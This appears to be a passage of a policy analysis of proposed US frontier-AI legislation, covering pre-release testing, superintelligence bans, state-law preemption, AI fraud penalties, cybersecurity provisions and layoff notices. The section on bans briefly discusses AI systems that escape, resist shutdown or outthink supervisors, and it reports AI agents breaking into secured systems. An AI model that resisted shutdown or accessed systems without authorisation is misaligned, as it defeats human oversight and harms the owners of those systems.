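Sens. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed mandatory testing in September 2025. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Department of Energy would test advanced models, and a company couldn't release one without taking part and providing the information the department requested. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The requirement is weaker than licensing because a company would have to take part in the tests but wouldn't have to pass them.

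The strongest reason to act before release is that some mistakes are permanent. If a company publishes the weights of a model that can help make a pathogen, a later emergency order can't remove the copies. Evaluating models before release also requires the company to provide evidence while it still needs the government's permission to sell. Under the July bill, officials must discover the danger themselves or hear about it from someone else, and then act in time.

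The strongest reply is that delay also does harm, which officials have an incentive to ignore. People would blame a regulator who approved a model that caused a disaster, but few would notice the patients or hospitals harmed by a six-month delay. A release rule also does not cover models that are dangerous inside the lab, including the unreleased one in the July incident.

Cost is a weaker objection, and the government would have more trouble hiring the specialists than paying for them. If it needed 120 of them to assess six companies, as in the earlier estimate for IVOs, and each cost $400,000 a year, the total would be $48 million, less than half of what the June draft would have authorized for CAISI.

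Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress has set up an agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place. His bill would also create criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards.

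The case for a ban is that penalties and emergency orders assume someone can still turn the model off. Supporters of the July bill have no good answer for a model that has already escaped. If a system could resist shutdown and outthink its supervisors, there might be no chance to act after the first failure. It would then make sense to require proof of control before anyone built the system, even if that meant giving up large benefits.

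The main difficulty is deciding what to ban. Crowell & Moring list three of the bill's criteria for superintelligence: the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. Today's models already speed up AI research, and the July break-in showed they can get into secured systems. If meeting one criterion were enough to trigger the ban, it would cover models that companies already sell. If a model had to meet all of them, a company could avoid the ban by removing one ability. A pause in the United States would also do little about foreign developers unless other governments joined.

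Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also called in November for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The July bill could move partway toward evaluation before release by giving the government 30 days to test any model that crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, including before wide internal use. The company could proceed after 30 days unless the Secretary issued an order, so the agency couldn't block a model just by failing to finish its work.

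## Deciding which state laws survive

A federal law on frontier AI would overlap with state laws that already require safety plans and incident reports. The Constitution makes valid federal law superior to state law, but Congress can choose how much state law to displace, or preempt.

With express preemption, Congress writes into the statute which state laws no longer apply. Under conflict preemption, which applies even without such a clause, a court sets aside a state law if nobody could obey both it and the federal law, or if it would seriously obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. Floor preemption is a milder kind of express preemption that displaces only state laws weaker than the federal law. The federal minimum wage works much like a floor, since it is $7.25 an hour but states can set a higher one, and California requires more than $16.

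Suppose federal law gives a company 72 hours to report stolen weights, California gives it 15 days, and another state gives it 24 hours. Conflict preemption would probably leave both state deadlines in place, because a company that reports to everyone within 24 hours obeys all three laws. A federal floor would remove California's deadline and keep the 24-hour one. An express preemption clause covering all state rules on incident reporting would remove both.

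### The three clauses

The June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives had the broadest clause. No state or local government could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Development meant what a developer does before deployment, such as training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The draft exempted generally applicable laws, lawsuits under state common law (the law that judges develop case by case) and rules on what happens once a model is deployed. The clause would have expired three years after enactment, at the same time as the draft's requirement for licensed verifiers.

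According to Bullock, much would have depended on the words "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption statute uses. He expects courts would have looked at a state law's practical effect, as the Supreme Court did in a 2012 case about slaughterhouses. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that couldn't walk. The Court held that federal law preempted California's ban because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate.

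By the same reasoning, a state rule on how chatbots talk to children could count as a rule on development if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. Bullock also says the clause would almost certainly have displaced a Texas law that prohibits developing AI systems with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material.

The July bill's clause is narrower. The U.S. House of Representatives text bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects:

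- disclosing how they test for and manage catastrophic risk
- audits and other outside checks of that work
- reporting safety and security incidents to a government

States would keep generally applicable laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules on their own purchase and use of AI. The exception for purchases may be broader than the sponsors intended. California couldn't order a developer to pass a state-approved audit, but it could perhaps refuse to buy from any developer that hadn't.

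The July clause has no end date, although commentators sometimes attribute the June draft's three-year limit to it. Utah state Rep. Doug Fiefia seems to have done so at a December 1 panel where, Keith reported, he criticized a three-year provision in the FRONTIER Act and said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." If the June draft had become law in 2027, states would have regained their authority in 2030 unless Congress renewed the clause. Under the July bill, they would regain it only if Congress repealed the clause.

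The November outline would turn the July clause into a floor. State laws more protective than the federal law would remain in force, and the federal law would override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Without bill text, nobody can check how the sponsors would define "more protective".

### Whether "new" spares existing laws

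The word "new" in the July bill could determine what happens to the three state laws on frontier safety, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If "new" means later in time, states can keep obligations they imposed before the federal law passed but can't add more. If it means additional to the federal obligations, California can't enforce SB 53's extra duties, even though they predate the federal law.

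A July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan supports the broader reading. It describes the clause as aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names all three laws. The ban on enforcing state requirements, as well as adopting them, also supports this reading.

But a state could reply that the June draft expressly barred states from continuing existing laws in effect, and that the sponsors dropped those words in July. A judge would give the statute's text more weight than a summary from one sponsor's office. Oddly, reading "new" as "additional" would also let a state keep enforcing a duty that exactly copied a federal one, with the state's own penalties, because that duty wouldn't be additional.

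The RAISE Act takes effect two days before the present Congress ends. Any federal law would almost certainly come later, so New York could make the same argument as California. The sponsors could settle the matter by adding "whether enacted before or after this Act" or by expressly exempting existing laws.

If the clause does displace existing laws, it could leave a gap, because it has no delayed start and would apply as soon as the bill became law. If the bill were enacted on July 1, 2027, California would have to stop enforcing its incident reporting rules that day. The federal reporting channel might not open until December 28, and the first federal safety plans wouldn't be due until July 1, 2028. If someone stole a model's weights in September 2027, the developer would have to report the theft under federal law but might have nowhere to send the report. Each state duty should end only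 when the corresponding federal duty begins.

### Seven state laws under the three clauses

In the table below, "falls" means that the state probably couldn't enforce the law's main duties. The last column is tentative because it relies on published descriptions of the November outline.

| State law | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Mostly falls; whistleblower part unclear | Unclear because of "new"; whistleblower part survives | Stronger duties survive; 15-day reporting deadline probably falls |
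| New York's RAISE Act: safety plans, incident reports, ownership filings | Mostly falls | Unclear because of "new" | Stronger duties survive; penalties unclear |
| Illinois's SB 315: similar duties plus outside audits | Mostly falls; whistleblower part unclear | Unclear because of "new"; whistleblower part survives | Stronger duties survive, including some audits |
| California's AB 2013: public summaries of training data | Falls | Probably survives | Probably survives |
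| California's SB 942: includes watermarks in AI-generated content | Watermarking part falls | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Connecticut's SB 5: a broad AI law that includes notices of AI-related layoffs | Layoff notices survive; any rules on building models are at risk | Layoff notices survive; the rest probably does too | Probably survives |
| Colorado's SB 189: the 2026 replacement for its AI Act, based on notices | Unclear | Probably survives | Probably survives |

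The June entries for AB 2013 and SB 942 follow the sponsors' interpretation. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt AB 2013 and the watermarking part of SB 942, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The office described the three frontier laws as "federalized", but Roll Call pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

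AB 2013 is more likely to survive under the July bill because the bill's preemption clause covers disclosures about training only if they relate to catastrophic risk. A summary of training data is mostly useful for other questions, such as whether the developer used copyrighted books.

It is harder to tell whether the June draft would have displaced Colorado's law. Bullock thinks it almost certainly would have, but that seems too confident for the whole law. If an employer has to tell job applicants that it uses AI to screen them, that duty applies after deployment, and the draft exempted such duties. Any duty on the developer to document a system before selling it would have been much more likely to be displaced. The Future of Privacy Forum found that many state AI laws mix these two kinds of duty.

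The whistleblower entries matter because the July bill has no whistleblower section. Protection from retaliation isn't one of the three covered subjects, so California employees would keep that protection even if the rest of SB 53 were preempted.

A bill that a state hasn't passed yet is an easier case, since its obligations would be later in time. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, HB 286, which died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable". It would require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The July bill would block both requirements. Utah could still require HB 286's separate child protection plans for popular chatbots, and could probably still give whistleblowers a right to sue.

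### Preemption without a federal duty

The July bill would shield far more companies from state law than it regulates. Its duties apply only to frontier developers, but its preemption clause covers any entity, however small, that builds, trains or owns an AI model, unless the entity only deploys the model.

The mismatch may be smaller than it looks for disclosures and audits, because those subjects concern catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks from frontier models. A state could therefore argue that it may still require safety plans for smaller models. A developer could answer that the clause uses the term "an AI model" throughout, and that the drafters would have written "frontier model" if they had meant only those models.

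The clause on incident reporting has no such limit. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". Suppose a company trains a small medical model with 10^22 operations, and the safeguard that stops it from recommending dangerous doses fails. The federal bill wouldn't require a report, and a state couldn't require one from AI developers either. To require a report, the state would need a broader law, such as one covering all medical software.

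The same would apply to the protein-design model ESM3, which is far below the federal compute threshold. If someone stole its weights, no federal or state AI law could require the developer to tell the government.

Some frontier developers would also fall outside both federal and state safety plan requirements. The pre-product lab from the earlier examples has too little revenue for the federal requirement to apply, and the July bill would bar states from requiring it to publish a safety plan.

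A drafter could close these gaps by displacing a state duty only where the federal law imposes a corresponding duty on the same company. Bullock proposed a similar approach, which he calls one-to-one preemption, in response to the June draft. States would give up their laws on catastrophic risk disclosure, audits and incident reports in exchange for strong federal rules on the same subjects. He thinks most AI safety advocates, and some of the child safety groups that opposed the draft, would then support the bill or at least stop opposing it.

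### Earlier attempts

The moratorium that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025 would have covered state laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It would have replaced them with almost nothing. Its supporters had offered to shorten it from ten years to five before the vote.

President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but a state may change one under pressure from lawsuits or lost funding. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled.

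In its March 20, 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". According to Lennett, states would have kept their generally applicable laws, including those protecting children and consumers, as well as zoning and rules on their own use of AI. "Undue" would be a poor statutory test because a state and a developer could disagree about whether almost any law's burdens are undue.

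In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The commission's theory is that federal law already preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Courts would make the final decision, and a conflict is hard to show while there are so few federal rules on AI.

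Sen. Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, released as a draft in March, has the mildest preemption clause. It would preempt state laws only where they conflict with the act, according to Mondaq. Courts would do much the same without the clause, and most stricter state laws would probably survive. At the December panel, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, also favored relying on ordinary conflict preemption, if Congress first matched the strongest state protections.

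### Arguments for one national rule

The largest figure in the debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies that has an interest in the outcome. In November 2025, CCIA estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, attributes to faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

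The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If preemption brought in only half as much extra tax revenue as Wagener expects, the savings would be about $320 billion. If it had no effect on adoption, they would be only about $39 billion.

The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The July bill would probably leave most of those laws in force, so it couldn't produce most of the savings even if the estimate were right.

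Conflicting requirements are a more concrete problem. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect to do it. He also worries that states will define AI products differently, and that small businesses will leave states where compliance costs too much.

These are reasonable complaints about state technology laws, but they don't apply well to the frontier laws. The three frontier laws use the same compute threshold, and their heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford lawyers in every state. The July bill also wouldn't resolve the conflict over age checks, because it leaves child safety to the states.

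Duplicate audits are a better example. If ten states each required an annual audit under their own standards, six companies would need 60 audits a year, and there may not be enough qualified auditors for even six audits.

The strongest argument for federal rules is that catastrophic risks cross state lines. An attacker in Ohio could use a model trained in California to shut down hospitals in Texas. Texans would suffer if California's rules were too weak, but they have no vote there. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

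The federal government is also better equipped to write and enforce technical rules. Bullock argues that Illinois lacks the staff and experience to run a complex auditing program for companies based elsewhere. In his view, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

All this is a good case for a federal law, but a weaker one for stopping states from adding to it, because a federal regulator can do its job while a state requires more. The main exception is a state rule that would affect people everywhere. Developers rarely build a separate model for each state, so if California required a safeguard that made a model less useful, customers in Texas would probably get the less useful model too.

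### Arguments for letting states go further

States can usually change their laws faster than Congress can. This matters for AI because the risks change quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three months later. States may also be more active in 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. Bullock considers the loss of future state laws a bigger drawback of the June draft than the loss of existing ones, because he expects stronger laws to become politically possible as the risks become harder to deny.

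Supporters of the July bill can answer that federal rules would change too, since the Under Secretary must review the minimum requirements for safety plans every year. But these reviews only help if the Under Secretary wants to strengthen the requirements. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who would choose the Under Secretary, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

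State laws can serve as a backstop when federal officials do too little. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn today's state protections into a federal ceiling. He argued that states had protected families over the past two decades while Congress stalled.

The sponsors' best reply is that state attorneys general could sue under the federal law. That would let states act if federal officials failed to enforce the rules, but not if the rules were too weak. If the Under Secretary allowed a lab to set its biology threshold at 90%, New York could sue the lab for breaking its own safety plan but couldn't require a lower threshold.

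A preemption clause can also weaken laws it wasn't meant to reach. In a June 16 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the June draft's clause in court. If a judge suspended a state law for two years during the case, a company would avoid two years of compliance even if it eventually lost. The July bill's list of subjects leaves less room for these lawsuits than the June draft's phrase "specifically regulating the development" did, though companies could still sue over the word "new".

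### Making a floor work

A floor would answer most of these objections, but it would give the industry much less than it wants because it would keep the strictest state laws, which usually cost companies the most. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective.

Reporting deadlines are easier to compare than penalties. New York's maximum penalty for a repeat violation is higher than the July bill's if the violation lasts one day, but probably much lower if it lasts 90 days.

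SB 315 requires audits of companies with enough revenue, while the July bill requires them only if a company also spends enough on AI. The conglomerate from the earlier examples, which spends too little on AI to need a federal audit, would still need one in Illinois. If a court compared the two audit requirements as a whole, it might decide that the federal one was stronger and displaced the Illinois one, leaving the conglomerate with no required audit.

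Congress should therefore have courts compare the laws duty by duty, and for each company separately. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, is a partial model. It lets "more stringent" state privacy rules survive, and federal regulations define that term for particular subjects, such as a patient's access to records.

Some state rules would be stricter without clearly improving safety. If a state required a developer to publish every test result in full, the public could check the developer's claims more easily, but criminals might learn how to get past its filters. The federal statute could preempt state rules that force a company to publish what federal law lets it redact for security reasons.

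Congress could also limit duplicate paperwork by requiring states to accept a copy of a company's federal incident report when it contains the information they ask for. The company would then write one report and add to it only for states that require more.

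## Provisions on fraud and cybersecurity

The June draft also had sections on fraud and cybersecurity, but the July bill dropped them all. Only one of them would have placed a duty on large frontier developers.

| Section of the June draft | What it would do | Who would have to obey it |
|---|---|---|
| 131 | Raise fines for fraud and money laundering, mainly when the criminal uses AI | Everyone |
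| 132 | Raise the fine for impersonating a federal official with AI | Everyone |
| 301 | Extend legal protection for sharing information about cyber threats to 2035 | Nobody, because sharing is voluntary |
| 311 (grants) | Pay maintainers of critical open-source software for security work | Maintainers who accept the money |
| 311 (model access) | Let those maintainers use AI models to find and fix flaws | Large frontier developers |
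| 321 | Study the security of model weights, data centers and open-source software | The Government Accountability Office (GAO) |

Dropping these sections probably made the July bill easier to handle. The House had sent the bill that the fraud sections came from to its Judiciary Committee, and the Homeland Security Committee handles information sharing, so keeping the sections would have involved more committees. But the sponsors also lost something to bargain with. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, another commentary from the Canary Institute, calls the information-sharing extension a carrot, because both industry and the administration want it.

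### Higher fines for fraud with AI

Sections 131 and 132 come from the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act*, as introduced in the U.S. Congress (2025) by Rep. Ted Lieu and Rep. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican. The table compares the maximum fine and prison term under that bill with those under current law, for one person convicted of one offense.

| Crime | Current law | Proposed, without AI | Proposed, with AI |
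|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mail or wire fraud | $250,000; 20 years | No change | $1 million; 20 years |
| Mail or wire fraud that affects a bank or exploits a declared disaster | $1 million; 30 years | $2 million; 30 years | Unclear; read literally, $1 million and 20 years |
| Bank fraud | $1 million; 30 years | No change | $2 million; 30 years |
| Money laundering | $500,000 or twice the amount laundered; 20 years | No change | $1 million or three times the amount; 20 years |
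| Impersonating a federal official | $250,000; 3 years | No change | $1 million; 3 years |

The June draft doesn't raise any maximum prison term and may accidentally lower one. The Canary Institute noticed that the draft raises the maximum fine for mail and wire fraud to $2 million but sets it at $1 million when the criminal uses AI, and concluded that using AI would make wire fraud cheaper. That is true only for frauds that affect banks or exploit disasters, since the $2 million maximum doesn't apply to ordinary fraud. For these bank and disaster frauds, the error is worse than the commentary suggests, because the AI clause also sets a maximum prison term of 20 years instead of 30.

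A judge might refuse to read the clause that way, but courts usually resolve real doubts about a criminal penalty in the defendant's favor. The previous Congress's version of the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* had the same wording. The sponsors could fix the mistake by stating that the AI clause never lowers a penalty.

### A scam with a cloned voice

Suppose a scammer copies a young man's voice from an online video. The scammer phones the man's grandmother in another state, pretends to be her grandson and says he needs $15,000 for bail. She transfers the money.

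This is already wire fraud, whether the voice came from software or a human mimic. The scammer faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The June draft would raise the maximum fine to $1 million and leave the maximum prison term unchanged. The larger fine would go to the government, not the grandmother, but courts must already order the scammer to repay her.

Now suppose he does the same to 60 families and takes $900,000. Federal law already lets a judge fine him up to twice his victims' losses or twice his own gain, if that is more than the ordinary maximum. His maximum fine is $1.8 million today, and the draft wouldn't change it. For ordinary wire fraud, the new $1 million maximum matters only when losses and gains are both below $500,000, and few small-time scammers could pay a fine that large.

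If the scammer had pretended to be a Social Security official, section 132 would apply too. IAPP described the draft's penalties for such impersonation as dramatically higher, which is accurate for the fine but not for the prison term. Prosecutors would usually add a wire fraud charge because it carries up to 20 years in prison instead of three.

Section 132 matters more when the impersonator doesn't want money. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act mentions a July 2025 case in which someone used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice in calls to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, apparently to get sensitive information. Such a case might justify a longer prison term, but the bill leaves the maximum at three years.

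### Proving that the criminal used AI

Because the AI clause raises the maximum fine, a prosecutor seeking the higher fine would have to prove to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant used AI. This could be difficult in the grandmother's case, because she probably didn't record the call and can't tell whether she heard software or a person. The best evidence would be on the scammer's computer or in the records of a voice-cloning service. By the time investigators had that evidence, they would usually have enough to convict him of ordinary wire fraud.

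The clause is also very broad. It applies to any fraud committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence", and it borrows a definition of AI that covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Someone who wrote a fraudulent letter and used a chatbot to correct the spelling could face the same higher maximum penalty as someone who cloned 60 voices.

A better clause would require that AI materially helped the criminal deceive people or reach more victims. Congress could also ask the U.S. Sentencing Commission to adjust its guidelines, which already recommend longer sentences for fraud that uses sophisticated means. Judges could then consider the use of AI when choosing a sentence below the existing maximum, without a separate jury finding.

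ArentFox Schiff also worries that the draft has no exception for defensive uses, such as testing a bank's fraud detection. This seems a small problem for section 131, because fraud requires an intent to defraud, and a bank that sends fake scam messages to its own staff has none. The worry is stronger for section 132, because a tester who pretends to be an FBI agent may already be at some risk under the impersonation law. An exception for authorized tests would therefore be useful.

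### Whether higher maximums deter

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center linked AI to about $893 million of the nearly $21 billion in reported losses, or about 4%. The true share is probably higher, since many victims don't know how the scammer deceived them, but the figure suggests most online fraud still works without AI.

Research on deterrence gives little reason to expect higher maximum penalties to deter much more crime. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of getting caught deters people much more than the length of an already long sentence. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok did find in *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007) that California's three-strikes law cut arrests by 17% to 20% among people with two strikes. But those people faced 25 years to life for another felony, while section 131 adds no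 prison time.

Federal fraud sentences are also far below the maximum, averaging roughly two years. The larger problem is that few scammers are caught. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center receives about a million complaints a year, while federal courts sentence well under 10,000 people for all kinds of fraud and theft. One scammer can cause many complaints, and states prosecute some cases, but the chance of punishment is clearly low, and it is even lower for scammers in countries that won't extradite them.

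Rules for companies that sell voice-cloning tools would probably help more. Consumer Reports examined six such products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful way to check whether a speaker had consented. Congress could require that check and make a company liable if it knowingly served scammers. Most of these companies are far below the frontier compute threshold, so the rule would need its own definition of a covered company.

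### Protection for companies that share threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the federal government, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains. Without the law, a bank that wanted to warn competitors about malicious software on its network would have more reason to worry that customers would sue over the shared data, that regulators would see an antitrust problem, or that a journalist would get the details through a public records request.

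The law was due to expire on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through short extensions in funding bills. It lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes that the February renewal applies retroactively from the original expiration date. That may help companies that shared information during a lapse, but they couldn't have counted on it at the time.

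The law now expires on December 11, 2026. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported that in early December congressional negotiators were discussing another temporary funding bill that would last until late March. If that bill follows the earlier pattern, it will extend the law for a few more months.

Section 301 of the June draft would have extended the cyber information-sharing law to 2035. DLA Piper traces the idea to a bill by Rep. Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican. The extension has made more progress since July than anything else in the draft's cybersecurity title. The House included a similar provision, section 1706, in the annual defense bill it passed on July 22. A coalition of 35 business groups asked negotiators on November 1 to keep the provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress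 for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The Senate failed to begin debate on its own defense bill in July, when a procedural motion got 50 of the 60 votes it needed.

The main opponent is Sen. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He told Roll Call that he would support a long extension if it also barred the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. The June draft's study of government pressure on AI companies wouldn't have met that demand, because Paul wants a prohibition. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both chambers in November, so Paul will lose the chair in January. A long extension could then pass more easily, though it will still need 60 votes in the Senate.

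It is unclear how much harm the uncertainty has done. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which companies share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share information or from sharing more. His concern is a good reason for a long extension, though it is not evidence that defenses have suffered badly.

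The 2015 text may need revision too. Daniel thinks it covers much of what AI defenders need but should mention attacks that copy a model through distillation. Such an attacker may only ask the model questions without breaking into anything, so an AI company could reasonably doubt whether warning its rivals counts as sharing a cyber threat. The House's section 1706 would add a definition of AI and update the procedures for sharing. Extending the law unchanged to 2035 would spare Congress repeated deadlines but remove the occasion for fixing the definitions.

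### Money and models for open-source maintainers

Open-source software is code that anyone can read and reuse. Banks, hospitals and governments depend on it, yet volunteers maintain some of the most important projects. Section 311 would let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) give grants to maintainers of widely used, critical projects for patches, maintenance and security audits, according to the June summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Large frontier developers would have to give eligible maintainers access to AI models for cybersecurity.

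The access duty would give maintainers a head start over attackers who use similar models, and the cost would be small. If 500 projects each used $20,000 of computing a year, the total would be $10 million, or $2 million each for five companies.

Maintainers also need time to deal with the flaws that a model finds. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer project curl, ended its cash rewards for bug reports in January 2026 after poor AI-generated reports overwhelmed his team. A better model would produce better reports, but someone would still have to check each one and write a patch that didn't break anything else. A maintainer who gets access to the model should therefore also get a grant that pays for the time to use it.

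Deciding whom to trust with access is harder. In 2024 an engineer discovered that someone using the name Jia Tan had put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used across much of the internet. Jia Tan had spent more than two years becoming one of its maintainers. If section 311 is drafted carelessly, someone like Jia Tan could demand access to a model that is very good at hacking.

A letter from the Office of Rep. Latta cites press reports from April 2026 that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more users access to Mythos, and that unauthorized users had gained access. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes the access under section 311 as controlled and limited to select models, which suggests the drafters recognized the risk of wider access.

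As part of those controls, CISA could verify maintainers' identities and limit each one to scanning their own project's code. For the most dangerous models, the developer could run the scan itself and send the maintainer the results. The statute should also specify whether access is free and whether it includes unreleased models. Otherwise, a developer might comply by giving maintainers an older model whose safeguards prevent it from examining exploits, which would be of little use to them.

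### The study of weight security

Section 321 would have GAO report on how well companies protect model weights and whether those protections are sufficient. Under the July bill, each large developer would describe its own weight security in its framework, so the GAO study would add an outside comparison of several companies. The study would also cover whether open-source maintainers have enough resources.

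GAO has broad rights to see federal agencies' records but much weaker rights to see those of private companies. A lab with poor security could decline to take part in a GAO review. Congress could require large developers to cooperate and let GAO publish its findings without naming companies.

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, is a different study, about how attackers and defenders use AI. House Republicans introduced four AI security bills the same month. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the bills would create a board to investigate major incidents, secure AI agents on federal systems, confirm the Department of Homeland Security's role in protecting the technology industry, and recruit AI experts for CISA. None would give maintainers grants or model access, or order the study of weights.

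### The attacks of fall 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster and cheaper than before but were not a new kind of attack, and the centre said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported.

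Extending the information-sharing law would have changed little, because it was already in force throughout those months. Higher fines for fraud would not have affected break-ins, and GAO would have barely started its study.

Model access might have helped with undiscovered flaws. In October, government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline after researchers disclosed critical flaws that AI had helped find in the programming language PHP, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). If PHP's maintainers had been scanning their code with the same models since the summer, they might have fixed the flaws first. In November, Sens. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, called for faster deployment of defensive AI tools. Section 311 would have been a modest step toward that.

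But most of the attacks exploited ordinary weaknesses. GAO describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services and old stolen credentials in February 2026 to break into devices with weak passwords and no second login step. Open-source maintainers can't fix weak passwords at a water utility. The June draft's most relevant provision may have been a little-noticed instruction to the Secretary of Homeland Security to plan outreach to small and rural operators of critical infrastructure. According to Nextgov, the outreach would have told them about threats and where to get help.

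A small utility also needs someone to respond when it asks for help. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had been sending out fewer alerts because of smaller staff and budgets. The White House has asked for deeper cuts. Restoring CISA's capacity would probably have prevented more of the fall's attacks than anything in the draft's cybersecurity title.

The draft also would not have addressed resold access. Congress could require large frontier developers to look for and close accounts that appear to serve many hidden customers. Attackers could still use open models, but they would lose some access to stronger ones.

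## Provisions on jobs and the workforce

Title II of the June draft covers work. Its only duty on employers would require large ones, such as banks or hospital chains, to disclose when AI contributed to a mass layoff, whether or not they develop AI. The rest of the title would fund education and require data collection and studies. The July bill dropped all of Title II.

### The layoff notice

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires large employers to give 60 days' notice before a mass layoff or plant closing. It covers employers with at least 100 full-time employees, as Mondaq's *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul Of WARN* explains. A layoff counts as a mass layoff if at least 500 people at one site lose their jobs within about a month, or at least 50 if they make up 33% of the site's workforce. A plant closing is the shutdown of a site, or of a unit within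 it, that puts at least 50 people out of work.

Under section 251 of the June draft, if AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the notice would also have to:

- say so
- describe the AI and how the employer uses it
- estimate the percentage of the job losses due to AI
- list anything the employer did to retrain workers first

An employer that retrained nobody could comply by reporting that. The Labor Department would have 300 days to publish guidance on what counts as a substantial factor and how to estimate the percentage. The duty would begin a year after enactment.

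The new duty covers only mass layoffs, and the WARN Act defines those to exclude plant closings. A company that replaced a third of a call center with AI agents would have to disclose it, but one that replaced everyone and closed the center would not. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and adding "or plant closing" would fix it.

Employers send WARN notices to workers and to state and local officials. Section 251 doesn't require anyone to forward the notices to the Labor Department or count them, so there could be thousands of AI statements without a national total. California's SB 951, which takes effect in July 2027, avoids this problem by requiring a state agency to publish a quarterly summary of jobs lost to technology, according to Giella (2026) in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*.

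### A company that cuts 400 jobs

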